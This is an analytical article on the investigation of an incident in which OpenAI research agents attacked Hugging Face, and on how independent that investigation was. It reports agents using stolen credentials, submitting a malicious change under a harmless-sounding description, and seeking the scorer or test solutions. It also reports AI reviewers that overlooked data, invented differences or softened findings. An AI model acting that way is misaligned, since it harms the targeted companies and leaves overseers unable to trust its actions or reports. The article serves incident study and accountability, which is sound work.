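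The researchers report that one agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another agent invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to understand and often didn't highlight the most important findings. The researchers didn't have time to read and use much of the output from several of the searches.

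The reviewers also tended to accept the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one incident, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a harmless-sounding description of the change. The AI reviewer didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second reviewer thought the first might have made the incident sound too serious, since the other agents on the board had approved the change.

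A more awkward problem is that about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that did the reviewing. Nearly all the others ran on an internal OpenAI research model. The researchers saw no sign that their reviewers were lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed. A model from another developer would have been a better choice for at least some of the searches.

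How far a reader can trust a finding depends on how much it relies on this review. An ordinary text search can find the transcripts that mention the board, and OpenAI's true times provided an outside check on the dates. But the figure of about 700 attackers is a count of labels from an AI reviewer. A search for agents that had thought about warning a person returned ten cases. Only three to six were real, and none of those agents went on to warn anyone. Planting known cases among the transcripts, as described in the previous section, would have shown how many real cases the reviewers missed.

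Even so, the researchers say the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI reviewers. Given the size of the data, they are very likely right.

### What Hugging Face could reconstruct

Hugging Face had to investigate the same attack as its target. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the summary of Hugging Face's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Most of the evidence came from a computer at another company, which the agents had taken over and used as a base. Hugging Face was lucky to retrieve "some of the agent logs" from it while fighting off the intrusion, and then compared them with the logs of its own systems.

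Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its first account, published on 16 July, says that the analysis covered the "full attacker action log" of more than 17,000 events. The later summary gives nearly the same number but describes it more carefully, as the actions that the company was "able to recover". The summary doesn't estimate how many actions are missing, and Hugging Face could hardly have calculated this, because it had no second list of the agents' actions to compare with.

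Hugging Face also used AI reviewers but had a different problem with them. The safety filters on the commercial models it tried first blocked the attack commands because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own computers. Running the model there also kept stolen passwords in the logs from leaving the company. Wijk and colleagues initially ran into the same kind of filter, but OpenAI could switch it off for them. An operator should find out before an incident whether its AI reviewer will process the most harmful entries in its logs.

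The two reconstructions agree on when the attack peaked. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks the 17,600 actions down by day, and 7,677 of them (44%) fall on 11 July, the day traffic on the agents' message board also peaked. This agreement is useful support because it comes from two different sets of logs, but the accounts aren't completely separate. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's report.

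They differ on why the agents did it. Hugging Face believed that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to their test. That was a sensible guess from what it could see, since the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets that appeared to be related to such tests. The chains of thought at OpenAI suggested that the agents were more interested in the scorer. AI reviewers analysed 100 agents that had joined the attack in its busiest hour and concluded that about 60% mainly wanted information about the scorer and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts. The researchers didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and many agents wanted both. Still, Hugging Face could not have made this distinction without access to the agents' reasoning.

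At first, neither company could explain the incident from its own records. Hugging Face knew what the attacker had done but not who it was, while OpenAI had the transcripts but hadn't looked at them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how the connection was made almost by chance, when OpenAI asked for some credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been.

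### Who controlled the access

Platformer points out that OpenAI was under no obligation to publish this much detail and let the outside researchers in voluntarily. The terms were roughly these:

| Matter | Terms |
|---|---|
| Period | OpenAI set it: 26 June to 13 July |
| Questions | Seven, agreed with OpenAI, one of them added at its request |
| Time on site | Six days, in three visits |
| Data | What OpenAI supplied; the researchers could ask for more but couldn't search its systems |
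| People | Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
| The main model | No access; OpenAI says its own researchers had none either |
| Publication | OpenAI could remove any non-public information |
| Payment | None, apart from the free computing |

OpenAI calls this an independent investigation. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also uses the more modest term "third-party assessment" and says the work informed the company's own analysis.

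The table makes it easy to argue that the investigation wasn't independent. The company under investigation decided which days mattered, approved the questions, picked the transcripts, provided the AI model that read them and had the right to redact the report. METR also depends on good relations with AI companies, and Wijk and colleagues write that they knew their report could discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. They say this influenced some of their decisions while drafting, editing and negotiating over redactions. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but a reader can't tell which sentences would otherwise have been harsher.

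The researchers say that they still stand by their substantive claims, and that OpenAI answered their questions openly and gave them more data when they asked. They also negotiated a useful safeguard, a statement at the top of the report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the text says so. If OpenAI had insisted on hiding something important, the researchers could have changed that statement. Readers can see some of the cuts. OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so the researchers paraphrased the others. It also removed their reasons for thinking that a first estimate of the activity lost to resets, 7.5%, was too high, so nobody outside can check that step.

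The strongest evidence for the investigators' independence is that they tested OpenAI's selection of the first batches of transcripts with their own method and told OpenAI that most of the attack was missing. OpenAI then provided the rest. Their findings deserve a good deal of trust on the questions they were allowed to ask.

The bigger weakness is that they weren't allowed to ask certain questions, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how good its own investigation was, whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, and how it had arisen in training. OpenAI admits that one of its teams had seen an agent use a message board in late May, more than six weeks before the attack. It also says that its present monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues tested neither statement. OpenAI did hire a security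 company, CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings, but readers still have to rely mostly on OpenAI and the advisers it chose to judge whether it should have stopped the agents earlier.

### Making such investigations routine

METR wants AI companies to keep systematic logs of incidents like this one and to investigate the most serious ones in depth. According to The Decoder, METR thinks these investigations should establish what motivated the agents and how training and deployment produced those motives. Ideally, independent researchers would carry out the investigations, or at least review them. The Hugging Face investigation only partly met this standard because it examined the agents' motives but not the origins of those motives.

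The US federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA have set out incident practices, dated October 2026, and Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. With a legal duty, an audit no longer depends on an invitation. But audits called independent can vary widely, as the Hugging Face case shows. Working from 285 transcripts that the company had selected, the auditors saw less than a third of the attack and missed the falsified entries. An audit rule would therefore need to let auditors define the search that selects the transcripts, test the result for completeness, and state publicly what the company refused to provide or removed from the report.
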